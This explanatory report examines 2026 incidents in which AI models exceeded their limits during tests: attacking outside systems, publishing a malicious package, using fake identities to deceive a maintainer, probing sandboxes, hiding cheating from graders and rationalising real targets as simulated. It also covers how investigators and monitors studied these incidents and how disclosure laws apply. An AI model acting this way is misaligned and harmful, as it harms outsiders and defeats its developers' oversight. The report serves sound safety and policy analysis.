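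Anthropic at first put the intrusions that began in Irregular's test environments down to honest mistakes. In September 2026 it released a study of them, which concentrates on the run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. In October, AISI's researchers reported on the July attempt to get malicious code past a real software maintainer in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), and Anthropic published its own assessment of the same test. All three investigate alignment, which UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given.

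### Reading the chain of thought

Inferring a model's motives from a transcript requires assuming that the model acts on the reasons it writes down. In the package run, Mythos 5's reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, and described the outside machines that installed the package as scripted parts of the exercise. Taken at face value, this reasoning shows that the model mistook real systems for simulated ones.

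Anthropic tested whether the evidence supported the model's mistaken belief that the system was simulated. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the run in isolation and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly labelled the output as real in only three places, about 1% of its actions. It attributed the output to a simulation in 72% of its actions and ignored the question in 27%. So the model was able to interpret the evidence correctly, but something in its situation during the run changed its interpretation.

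The two figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic asked the copies a question that the original was never asked. Leaving out the 27% of cases where the reasoning did not address the question makes little difference, since the rest still favored "real" only about 1.5% of the time. A better objection is that the copies had not read the prompt, which told the original that it had no internet access. Some of the gap may reflect trust in those instructions. Showing the copies the original prompt with each output would separate that trust from the bias Anthropic suspects.

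The unreleased research model in another of the incidents did investigate whether its internet access was real, and wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. During this stretch, it took 31% of the evidence as a sign that the internet was real, while fresh copies of the model took 66% that way. When Anthropic replayed the stretch, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time, so the original error was not a rare one.

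A persuasive chain of thought can also mislead its readers, including monitors. One of Anthropic's monitors, an AI system that reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the package run when it could see the reasoning and about 50% when the reasoning was removed. Evaluators who rely on AI graders should have them read a sample of transcripts with and without the reasoning.

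Reasoning that doesn't mention real harm is also hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed AISI's incident with several models and found explicit reasoning about real harm in 11–57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model. In the rest, the model may not have considered the harm, or may have considered it without writing about it.

### Asking the model

An investigator can cut off an old transcript at a chosen point, insert a question as if a person had interrupted the run, and collect many answers. Treating those answers as explanations assumes that the model knows why it acted, that it will say so, and that its answers are not artifacts of the question.

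Anthropic asked Mythos 5 at many points in the package run whether its actions might affect real systems, and the answers shifted a great deal. Soon after the model settled on its plan, up to 88% of answers acknowledged that they might. That share had fallen to about 15% by action 250, out of about 1,880, and was near zero when the model published the package. It jumped to about 40% later, when the scaffolding replaced the older part of the record with a summary. If the answers reflected a settled belief, shortening the record should not have changed them.

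Anthropic also tried describing the answer as a private note that no operator would read, and admissions of possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. The model may have been withholding admissions when it expected people to read them. But it still admitted nothing in most of the private answers, Anthropic does not consider the effect large, and the word "private" may itself prompt the model to confess.

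When the model conceded some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less. When two answers contradict each other like this, at least one cannot be an honest report.

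Opus 4.7, which had attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, gave a different account. In 89% of answers it said the company was real, and in 75% it said it had authorisation. When asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, it conceded every time that it had no authorisation. The second question strongly suggested the answer, so the consistency of these concessions is weaker evidence than it appears.

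AISI's results depended heavily on the wording of the question. Järviniemi and colleagues looked for models that would attack in situations where, if asked, they said attacking was harmful. Six of seven models showed this inconsistency when asked whether a real person would be harmed, but only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly did when asked whether the maintainer was real.

The same researchers collected 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 34% it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer had to be part of it, which assumes the conclusion. In 12% it took the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was fake.

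Every invalid argument that AISI found favoured carrying on. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, in which the desired conclusion steers the argument. Mythos 5 produced more of these arguments than less capable Claude models, so lack of ability is a poor explanation. The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model that usually answers "simulated" has few occasions to argue badly for "real". Changing what the model knows and observing what it does provides stronger evidence.

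### Replaying edited transcripts

In a replay, the investigator returns to a point in the transcript, changes one detail and lets the model continue many times. The investigator can then compare the model's actions without relying on its account of them. Another AI system usually writes the replies to the model's commands, so nothing reaches the outside world.

Anthropic restarted the package run at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. If a mistaken belief had caused the behaviour, correcting the belief should have made it less frequent. This result is better evidence against an honest mistake than anything the model said about itself.

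A blunter statement did work. Anthropic added one line to the latest tool output, stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. The model then never used its original route to publish the package, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one.

Another experiment added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

| Turns between the reminder and the next action | Replays in which the model stopped |
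|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, in which a few turns of the model's own activity weaken an instruction. The runs in its incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a rule that appears only once, in the opening prompt, may have much less effect by the time it matters. However, the experiment went back only three turns, and a standing rule could weaken differently from a reminder that arrives mid-run.

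Opus 4.7's behavior changed when it was told that access was not permitted, but not when it saw more evidence that the company was real. It acted against the real company in about 69% of unedited replays, and in 67% when a registration record showed that the business was several years old. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and in most of those cases the model read material without changing anything. A note from the operator cut it to zero. A clear statement of scope, which Anthropic's prompts had lacked, might well have prevented that incident.

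Replays can also show that good behaviour was luck. The research model had stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name, but it did so in only 5.5% of replays of up to ten actions. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰). Anthropic warns that the decisions may not be independent, in which case the model might have continued indefinitely.

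That model behaved very differently when it was given a way to end the task. Anthropic changed the instructions to say that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In replays from the point where its target had gone offline, the model ended the task within four turns every time. Evaluators can add such an option with little effort.

Edits have side effects, which a good experiment measures. Anthropic also inserted a sentence at the start of the research model's next piece of reasoning. When the sentence said that the environment was real, the model stopped in every replay, but even a neutral sentence raised the stopping rate from 5.5% to 14%. Most replays begin after the model has misbehaved, so they may measure how readily it continues better than how readily it starts.

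### Why a statement worked in one study and failed in the other

Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary of its earlier work that Mythos 5 would have received. They first removed misleading words, because the original had described real people as simulated. Then they added up to 16 details suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. After about four edits, the model more often than not answered, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in all 25 replays (95% Wilson interval 87–100%).

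This seems to contradict Anthropic's September result, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Anthropic, September | AISI, October |
|---|---|---|
| Unsanctioned act | Publishing a malicious package | Getting malicious code past a maintainer |
| Internet access in the original test | Open by mistake; the prompt denied it | Open by design |
| Starting point | Before or as the model committed to its plan | As the model was about to submit the code |
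| Place of the new information | Latest tool output | Summary of earlier work |
| Length of replay | 5 turns | Up to 50 turns |
| What counted as continuing | Using the original route | Completing, attempting or preparing a harmful act against the maintainer |
| Result of the strongest factual statement | 0% used the original route; 22% sought a simulated one | 25 of 25 continued |

In its replays, AISI gave the model more turns in which to misbehave and counted preparation as well as the act. Some of the replays in which the model looked for another way to publish the package might also have counted as continuing under AISI's definition, so part of the contrast comes from the scoring.

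The statements also addressed different questions. In the package run, Mythos 5 justified its plan by saying that the internet was simulated, and one line in the tool output contradicted that. In AISI's test, the model was deliberately given open internet access, as Anthropic's October assessment stresses. A model could accept that it was using a real website and still argue that the testers had planted the maintainer there. Some of AISI's edits ruled this out, but they appeared in a long summary alongside statements that suggested the opposite, which the model could use to discount them.

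The position of the information cannot fully explain the result, because an instruction in the same summary worked where 16 factual edits had not. When AISI added a section telling the model not to attack, the model continued in only three of 25 replays (12%, with an interval of 4–30%). Similarly, Anthropic's scope reminder stopped 90% of replays immediately. In both studies, facts about the target had less effect than a plain instruction, except for one unambiguous line in Anthropic's study.

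The three remaining attacks are still worrying. AISI points out that a scope rule would normally come from the developer or user, not from a summary of past work, so a model has some excuse for giving the summary less weight. But it is hard to think of a good reason to attack a stranger despite a prohibition.

A fairly small experiment of 100 replays could resolve much of the disagreement. Using AISI's transcript, an investigator could put one sentence about the maintainer either in the summary or in the latest tool output, and start the replay either before the model chose its plan or just before it submitted the code. Running each of the four combinations 25 times, with the same definition of continuing, would show whether the sentence's position or the model's commitment to its plan mattered more.

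Anthropic's October assessment also raises the question of how to judge the conduct, apart from its cause. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the company called the use of fake identities against the maintainer "a severe form of dishonesty". That judgement is easier to defend if the model had reason to think it was deceiving a real person. AISI's replays support the judgement, because Mythos 5 continued under conditions where, if asked, it would say that a real person would be harmed. The replays do not establish that the model was considering that harm during the original run.

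### Looking inside the model

Interpretability tools examine a model's activations, so they don't rely on what the model writes. Anthropic used two. One, which it also used on Mythos 5.1, turns activations into plain-language descriptions. The other scores how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. Interpreting the output of either tool requires assuming that it reflects something the model is representing, which is difficult to verify.

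In the package run, Anthropic found 234 actions where the model's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated. For 44 of them (19%), the descriptions of the model's activations contained a sign that the environment was real, although the surrounding text expressed no doubt. Activations linked to words such as "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, against 8.2% in comparable text. These results are consistent with the model having doubts that it did not write down, but the difference between 11.6% and 8.2% is small, and the tool that describes the activations sometimes invents things.

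The tool also described some of Mythos 5's reassuring answers as rationalisations, and did so consistently for 103 of 2,430 answers (4%). Anthropic's innocent explanation is that the model was writing an argument for continuing, and a description of that text would naturally say so. For the research model, Anthropic compared such answers with ones in which the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. The tool did not reliably describe those as rationalisations. This makes it less likely that the descriptions are pure noise, but it doesn't rule out the innocent explanation, because an answer that accepts stopping contains no argument for continuing.

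Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That experience is a weak reason to trust them when the question is whether they are honest. The replays deserve the most weight on that question, and the activations can at best support the replay results.

### Looking for a cause in training

Even a convincing account of why a model misbehaved in one run does not explain where the tendency came from. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task, but they had no access to the training process. Anthropic had that access and still found no single root cause.

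Anthropic found one decision that probably contributed to the misbehaviour. Before release, it trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them with exercises that teach a model to respect limits, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only for accepting failure. Staff found the version trained without them more usable, and its alignment scores were only slightly worse, within the variation Anthropic was used to, so the company released that version. Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake.

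The evidence comes from a later experiment in which Anthropic started from a checkpoint midway through training and trained another version with more of these exercises. Anthropic scored the models' reasoning for bias on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1 and the new version about 2.8. The effect is plausible, but the comparison rests on only 12 simulated scenarios. It also does not exactly recreate the original choice, because the released version's training also added a penalty for asking unnecessary questions.

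Training on simulations may encourage models to mistake real systems for fake ones. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that the website or program was fake. It was right about that in training, but a model that learns to assume unfamiliar systems are fake, and that such behaviour is acceptable in fake systems, is dangerous when the system is real.

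### Full simulation

Replays start from one unusual transcript. To find out whether the behaviour is more general, investigators build new scenarios from scratch and run many models through them. This method assumes that a model behaves in the simulation as it would in the real situation.

Anthropic built a capture-the-flag task that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and counted the runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. AISI wrote 100 scenarios, each of which gave the model a permitted target and a record of failed attempts to reach it. The AISI column below shows how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

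| Model | Anthropic: any severely harmful action | AISI: attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not reported | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not reported | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not reported | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not reported | 0% |

Both studies found that Mythos 5 misbehaved far more often than the other models, so that finding is fairly secure. The rates themselves are unreliable. Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in a third of Anthropic's runs but in only about one of AISI's 300. Differing definitions explain some of the gap, since creating a fake identity was enough to count as misbehaviour in Anthropic's test. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of AISI's runs but attempted delivery in only 8%. Anthropic's simulator was also set up to draw out bad behaviour, and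 the company says its rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce.

A low attack rate can have several causes. When Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did not attack in AISI's scenarios, the stated reason in their reasoning was usually that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. For GPT-5.5, it was usually a practical obstacle, so its rate of zero is less reassuring than it looks and might rise in an easier environment. Opus 4.8 reached the transcript length limit in 153 of 200 runs, and Järviniemi and colleagues think its rate could be higher in longer tests.

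In one of two other kinds of scenario that Anthropic tested, the model could finish a task only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst performer in all its replicas, but it also reports that the older Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70% of runs in this scenario.

The other scenario imitated parts of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight released models Anthropic tested carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its scoring did in 38% of runs. This suggests that careless reward schemes can produce such behaviour, though it does not show that they did at OpenAI.

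### What models make of the simulation

A test may overstate the danger if the model decides nothing is real and acts more recklessly than it would outside the test, or understate it if the model suspects its conduct is being tested and behaves better.

GPT-6 Astra's result has the first problem. In AISI's scenarios, Astra attempted delivery in 32% of runs, compared with 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 89% of runs, Astra's reasoning correctly stated that the tool outputs were fabricated. Sol's reasoning did so in 24% of runs, and the other models' in less than 10%. AISI therefore left Astra out of its main replay analysis.

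The 32% is still evidence that Astra will ignore the limits of its task, because its instructions put these targets out of scope whether or not they were real. Whether it would attack a real outsider depends on how often it would mistake a real system for a fake one. Mythos 5 made that mistake, or at least wrote as if it had, both in the package run and in AISI's July test. Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI has reported models mentioning being in a simulation at a rate of 0.76% in its internal use. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's output describes the setting as simulated. That seems right, as long as evaluators also report how often the output did so.

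Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of AISI's runs, but the reasoning of newer Claude models did so much more often. AISI therefore cannot tell how much of the fall from 60% to 1% or less reflects better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains the change.

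Anthropic's September study provides some evidence that training was the cause. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often than Mythos 5 that they were in a simulation, and they did less harm even when they did. The experiment with additional training exercises also supports this explanation. These results don't rule out an effect of test awareness. If the newer models still rarely did harm when the same scenarios looked less like a test, training would be the better explanation.

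### One in 23,500 and four in five

Anthropic's first review found intrusions in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. In its simulated replica, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. The first rate is a share of all the runs reviewed and the second is a share of the runs in the replica, so they don't justify dismissing the incidents or predicting disaster.

The 141,006 runs were cyber tests in which Anthropic thought that a model could have reached the internet. Most presumably gave the model little reason to leave its task. The replica put the model in a trap every time, with no permitted solution and a way out that led to other people's systems. The two rates are related by

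P(intrusion) = P(trap) × P(intrusion | trap)

where the last term is the chance of an intrusion once the model is in the trap. If that chance was 82%, six intrusions imply about seven traps, or one in every 19,000 runs. If it was 10%, they imply about 60 traps, or one in every 2,350. The six intrusions fit either case, and Anthropic says that it does not know how often such conditions arise in deployment.

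Even this calculation combines different models. Of the six runs, four involved Opus 4.7, one involved Mythos 5 and one involved the research model. The September study does not divide the 141,006 runs by model, so its total cannot be used to calculate a rate for Mythos 5. The calculation also gives a short run the same weight as one that lasted 34 hours.

After finding a seventh run that its first search had missed, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, including training episodes and tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as serious. The resulting rate of about one in 69 million is useless as an estimate of risk in cyber tests, because most of those transcripts probably came from situations where an intrusion was never likely.

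AISI's test provides another rate, nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. The test took place on the real internet, so it was more realistic than the replica. However, the rate comes from a single comparison of two cyber ranges, in which later agents found what earlier ones had left behind.

We do not know how often models encounter such traps in real work. If traps are as rare as one in 19,000 runs, spot checks would seldom find one. To measure this, a developer would have to search all its transcripts for tasks with no permitted solution and an open route to outside systems, and count both the runs in which the model stopped and those in which it attacked.

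## What developers publish and what the law requires

Nearly everything outsiders know about the incidents of 2026 comes from documents that the developers and AISI wrote. These documents differ a lot in what they contain and how much of it anyone else can check.

### Five kinds of document

| Document | Usual contents | Usual omissions | What a reader can recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Scores at release, a short account of the methods, some outside results | Token budgets, private tasks, transcripts | Scores on public benchmarks, if the same version is available |
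| Risk report | The developer's argument that it has the risks under control, including risks from internal use | The raw results behind the argument | The reasoning, but not the evidence |
| Incident post | What happened, which models took part, a first explanation | Causes still under investigation; names of those affected | Little, unless an affected organisation publishes its own account |
| Technical report | A dated sequence of events, the controls that failed, planned changes | Full transcripts; some names | Events that left traces on somebody else's systems |
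| Released transcript | The model's actions, its reasoning and the replies it received | Redacted passages; all the runs the developer kept back | The developer's reading of that run |

Developers publish incident posts sooner than other disclosures, but these posts contain the least detail. On 21 July, OpenAI described the models and the test conditions but did not say when the intrusion happened, when it discovered the intrusion, or how many runs there were. Fortune (2026) reported that week that AI executives were publicly demanding more information. OpenAI added seven bullet points on 28 July, while Hugging Face published a report that was 23 pages long in Fortune's printout. OpenAI published a longer summary on 26 August, five weeks after its first post.

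The attacked organisation's account is the best check on the developer's. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response, a match OpenAI could not have established alone. The two accounts are not fully independent, since OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's report. This check is impossible when the victim noticed nothing, as with the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July.

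In its technical report, OpenAI admits that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A company has little reason to invent such an admission, so it is easier to believe than the report's favourable claims. The evidence that customers' data was unaffected comes from OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI engaged CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings, but readers see only OpenAI's summary of that work.

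A transcript lets readers dispute the developer's account of what happened. Anthropic released the run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package, so anyone can check its claim that the model's reasoning seldom treated the internet as real. Outsiders would need access to Mythos 5 to repeat the replays, and access to its internals to repeat the activation analysis. Anthropic chose this run from seven, but the choice wasn't flattering, since this was the run that worried the company most. It withheld the others in July to protect the organisations affected.

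Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. (These are unrelated to the 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's test.) A long list may mean that a company's models behave badly or that the company searched hard. If one developer searches 10 million transcripts and publishes 19 cases, its rate is about two per million. If another searches 10,000 and finds none, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 300 per million, so its rate could be more than 150 times as high as the first developer's. A count of incidents is hard to interpret without the number of transcripts searched, which Anthropic gave.

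Anthropic says it is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour between system cards, with criteria for what it reports and when. This would make it easier to interpret a lack of reported incidents. At present, readers can't tell whether a developer that reports none found none or decided not to publish them.

### The cyber sections of system cards

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish only some of the details a reader needs to interpret a cyber score. Those details are the version tested, the token budget, the number of attempts, the outside testers and any redactions.

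In its card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave the number of attempts on each benchmark but no token budget, and it did not name its outside partners. Its card for Mythos 5.1 is clearer about the classifiers but ambiguous about the safety training.

OpenAI counts a model as passing a cyber range if it succeeds in at least one of 16 attempts, so a pass doesn't show how reliably the model succeeds. A model that succeeds in only 5% of attempts would pass 56% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁶), and one that succeeds in 17% would pass about 95% of the time, almost as often as a model that never fails.

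Google's score of zero for Gemini 3 Pro on CyScenarioBench is useful for comparison with other companies' scores on the same test, but it is weak evidence about Gemini's abilities without the budget and the number of attempts.

McFadyen and colleagues found that such omissions are common. The missing facts would fit on one line, such as "release version, classifiers off, safety training on, 50 million tokens, five successes in 16 attempts, also tested by AISI, one task description removed". A developer could print such a line under every score without helping an attacker.

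### What three American states require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires developers to publish a "transparency report" when they release a new frontier model. A large developer must include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may put all this in its system card. For cyber risk, two sentences could arguably be enough: "We assessed the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and found it below our threshold. No outside evaluators took part."

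New York and Illinois have copied much of California's wording. New York's governor signed the amendment to the RAISE Act in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The governor of Illinois signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July (Digital Policy Alert). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* gives the Illinois act's starting dates, and Carahsoft, a technology supplier, summarises its fines.

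| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; transparency and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours, on the same test |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
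| What the public sees | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | An anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | An anonymised yearly summary from 2029 |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer must also have annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of its revenue for a year. Because the definition depends on computation rather than ability, a developer doesn't have to report on a model that is very capable at hacking if its training used fewer operations. Outsiders can't check how many operations were used unless the developer publishes the number.

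Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This is a good rule, but it applies only to redactions, so a developer that leaves the token budget out of a summary doesn't have to explain the omission.

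The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer can be fined for breaking its own published safety framework. This gives its promises some legal force, but it also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

Most testing of unreleased models is not made public. Under the laws, giving a model to someone mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so the developer of Mythos 5 can give it to AISI or Irregular without having to publish a transparency report. OpenAI's internal research model would not have needed a report either, because OpenAI never planned to release it. Large developers must send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but the summaries are confidential.

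California also bars developers from stopping or punishing employees responsible for assessing critical safety incidents when they have reasonable cause to warn the attorney general or a federal authority of a serious danger or a violation of the law. Because this protection is for employees, a contractor's staff would have to rely on other protections, even though they may be the first to read a worrying transcript.

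### What an Illinois audit would check

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois will have to hire an independent auditor each year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer published, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

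The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, not whether the test results are correct, and the law does not require the auditor to rerun any tasks. If the framework commits the developer to testing every model with a budget large enough for scores to level off, the auditor can look for curves that show this. If it requires only "appropriate cyber evaluations", a weak test may comply.

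The duty to report incidents is in a different section of the law from the one the auditor checks. The auditor can examine how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, because the framework must describe that process, but the law does not require the auditor to determine whether the developer reported every incident it should have. The state, too, receives the redacted version of the audit report. Even so, this will be the first of these arrangements to give someone outside the company a legal right to compare the published account with the full one.

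### "Appropriate" access in Europe

The three state laws require a developer to explain how it uses outside evaluators, but they don't require it to use any before release. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is stronger on this point because its signatories agree to give such evaluators "appropriate" access. But "appropriate" is vague. A developer might well apply it to the ten business days METR had with Mythos 5.1, although Charnock and colleagues would want at least twice that.

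A signatory could settle the matter for its own models by stating in each system card which version the evaluators had access to, for how long, and what they asked for but did not get. The refused requests would be the most useful part, because evaluators can't easily show what they would have found with more access.

### Whether the July incidents were reportable

Only California's law was in force in July 2026, but all three laws define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. There are four kinds:

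- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception.

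Nobody reported a death or injury from any of the July incidents, which rules out the first and third kinds. Whether any of them was of the second kind depends on what it means for a catastrophic risk to materialise. The laws define such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An unsupervised cyberattack by a model is one of the listed causes. On the most natural reading, the risk materialises only when losses reach that scale, and no one has reported losses close to that from the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator could argue that any harm from an unsupervised cyberattack is enough, but that reading would make the thresholds largely redundant.

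The fourth kind fits OpenAI's case best. Its agents fraudulently gained administrator rights inside the company, and OpenAI found that models had sometimes tried to hide their cheating from automatic graders. OpenAI could reply that the models were trying to finish a task, not escape oversight, and it saw little sign that they tried to mislead human reviewers. The exception for evaluations is a poor defence, because ExploitGym tests whether a model can exploit software, not whether it will deceive OpenAI. The conduct must also have shown a materially higher catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's statement that the capabilities on display "represent a critical shift in the security landscape" would make it harder to argue that it did not.

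Anthropic's cases probably fall outside the definition. The sandbox was open by mistake, and Anthropic found no attempt by its models to hide what they had done. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 deceived outsiders, but the definition covers only deception of the developer. Any duty to report would have been Anthropic's, because AISI is not a developer.

These conclusions seem the wrong way round, because a model that secretly disables a monitor in an office may be reportable, while one that invents people to get malicious code into public software is not. A simpler rule would require a report whenever a model under the control of a developer or its contractor gains unauthorised access to an outsider's system, whatever the damage. It would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion and all of Anthropic's cases, though it would also produce some trivial reports. New York may not need a new law for this,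 because its office can consider further reporting requirements when it writes the detailed rules.

Incident reports are exempt from public-records laws in all three states, so the public can't find out whether OpenAI sent one to California.

### How long disclosure took

| Case | Conduct | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Publication | Discovery to publication | First conduct to publication |
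|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | 1 day | 13 days |
| Anthropic's first three cases | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July | 6 days | At least 3 months |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | Before publication | 4 August | 7 days | 10 days |
| OpenAI and Medicare | 18 June | Mid-August | 10 September | 24 September, by the Australian government | About 40 days | 98 days |

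In the July cases, all three organisations published within a week of learning what had happened. OpenAI was quickest, but it published very little on the first day. AISI took a week and published a technical report along with its post.

OpenAI's one-day delay also depends on what counts as discovery. The delay was 16 days if counted from the alarm of 5 July, and eight weeks if counted from the first sighting of forbidden internet access in late May. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI noticed the intrusion well after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI had been alerted.

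Most of Anthropic's delay in disclosing cases came before anyone looked for them. Its first search missed a fourth case, which dates from January. Anthropic found that case in August and published it in September.

The state laws do little to shorten this part of the delay, because their deadlines run from discovery. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so the deadline never starts for a developer that doesn't read its transcripts. New York and Illinois are a little stricter, because their 72 hours can begin once the developer has learned facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if nobody has yet drawn that conclusion. If the events of July had been reportable under such a law, a regulator could have asked whether OpenAI's 72 hours began on 5 July.

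Publishing quickly reduces accuracy, as Anthropic later acknowledged in its own case, but it also alerts other developers, which a confidential filing does not. OpenAI's post prompted Anthropic to begin its review two days later. If OpenAI had only sent a report to an office in California, Anthropic might have kept running tests with an open connection.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI model researching the cost of public healthcare in Australia got into parts of a government statistics service that the government says were not public. OpenAI says the model reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names (Novaknown, *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had also written files to an internal server, which OpenAI did not confirm in its account. Both sides said there was no evidence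 that the model had reached patients' records. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might be affected.

The model's task was unrelated to hacking, so an evaluator that monitored only its cyber tests would have missed this case. OpenAI missed it for about two months, then found the activity in mid-August while reviewing older training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face intrusion.

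According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian and TechCrunch, OpenAI sent a five-paragraph email on 10 September to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff read it the next day. The agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cybersecurity, on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays within the Australian government. Prime Minister Albanese said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

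Of the 96 days between the access and the agency's first questions, about 58 passed before OpenAI noticed the access, about another 26 before it wrote to the agency, and another 12 before the agency asked for more information. OpenAI said it had wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its explanation is weak because in July it had told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, long before it understood what had happened, and Anthropic had begun notifying organisations within three days.

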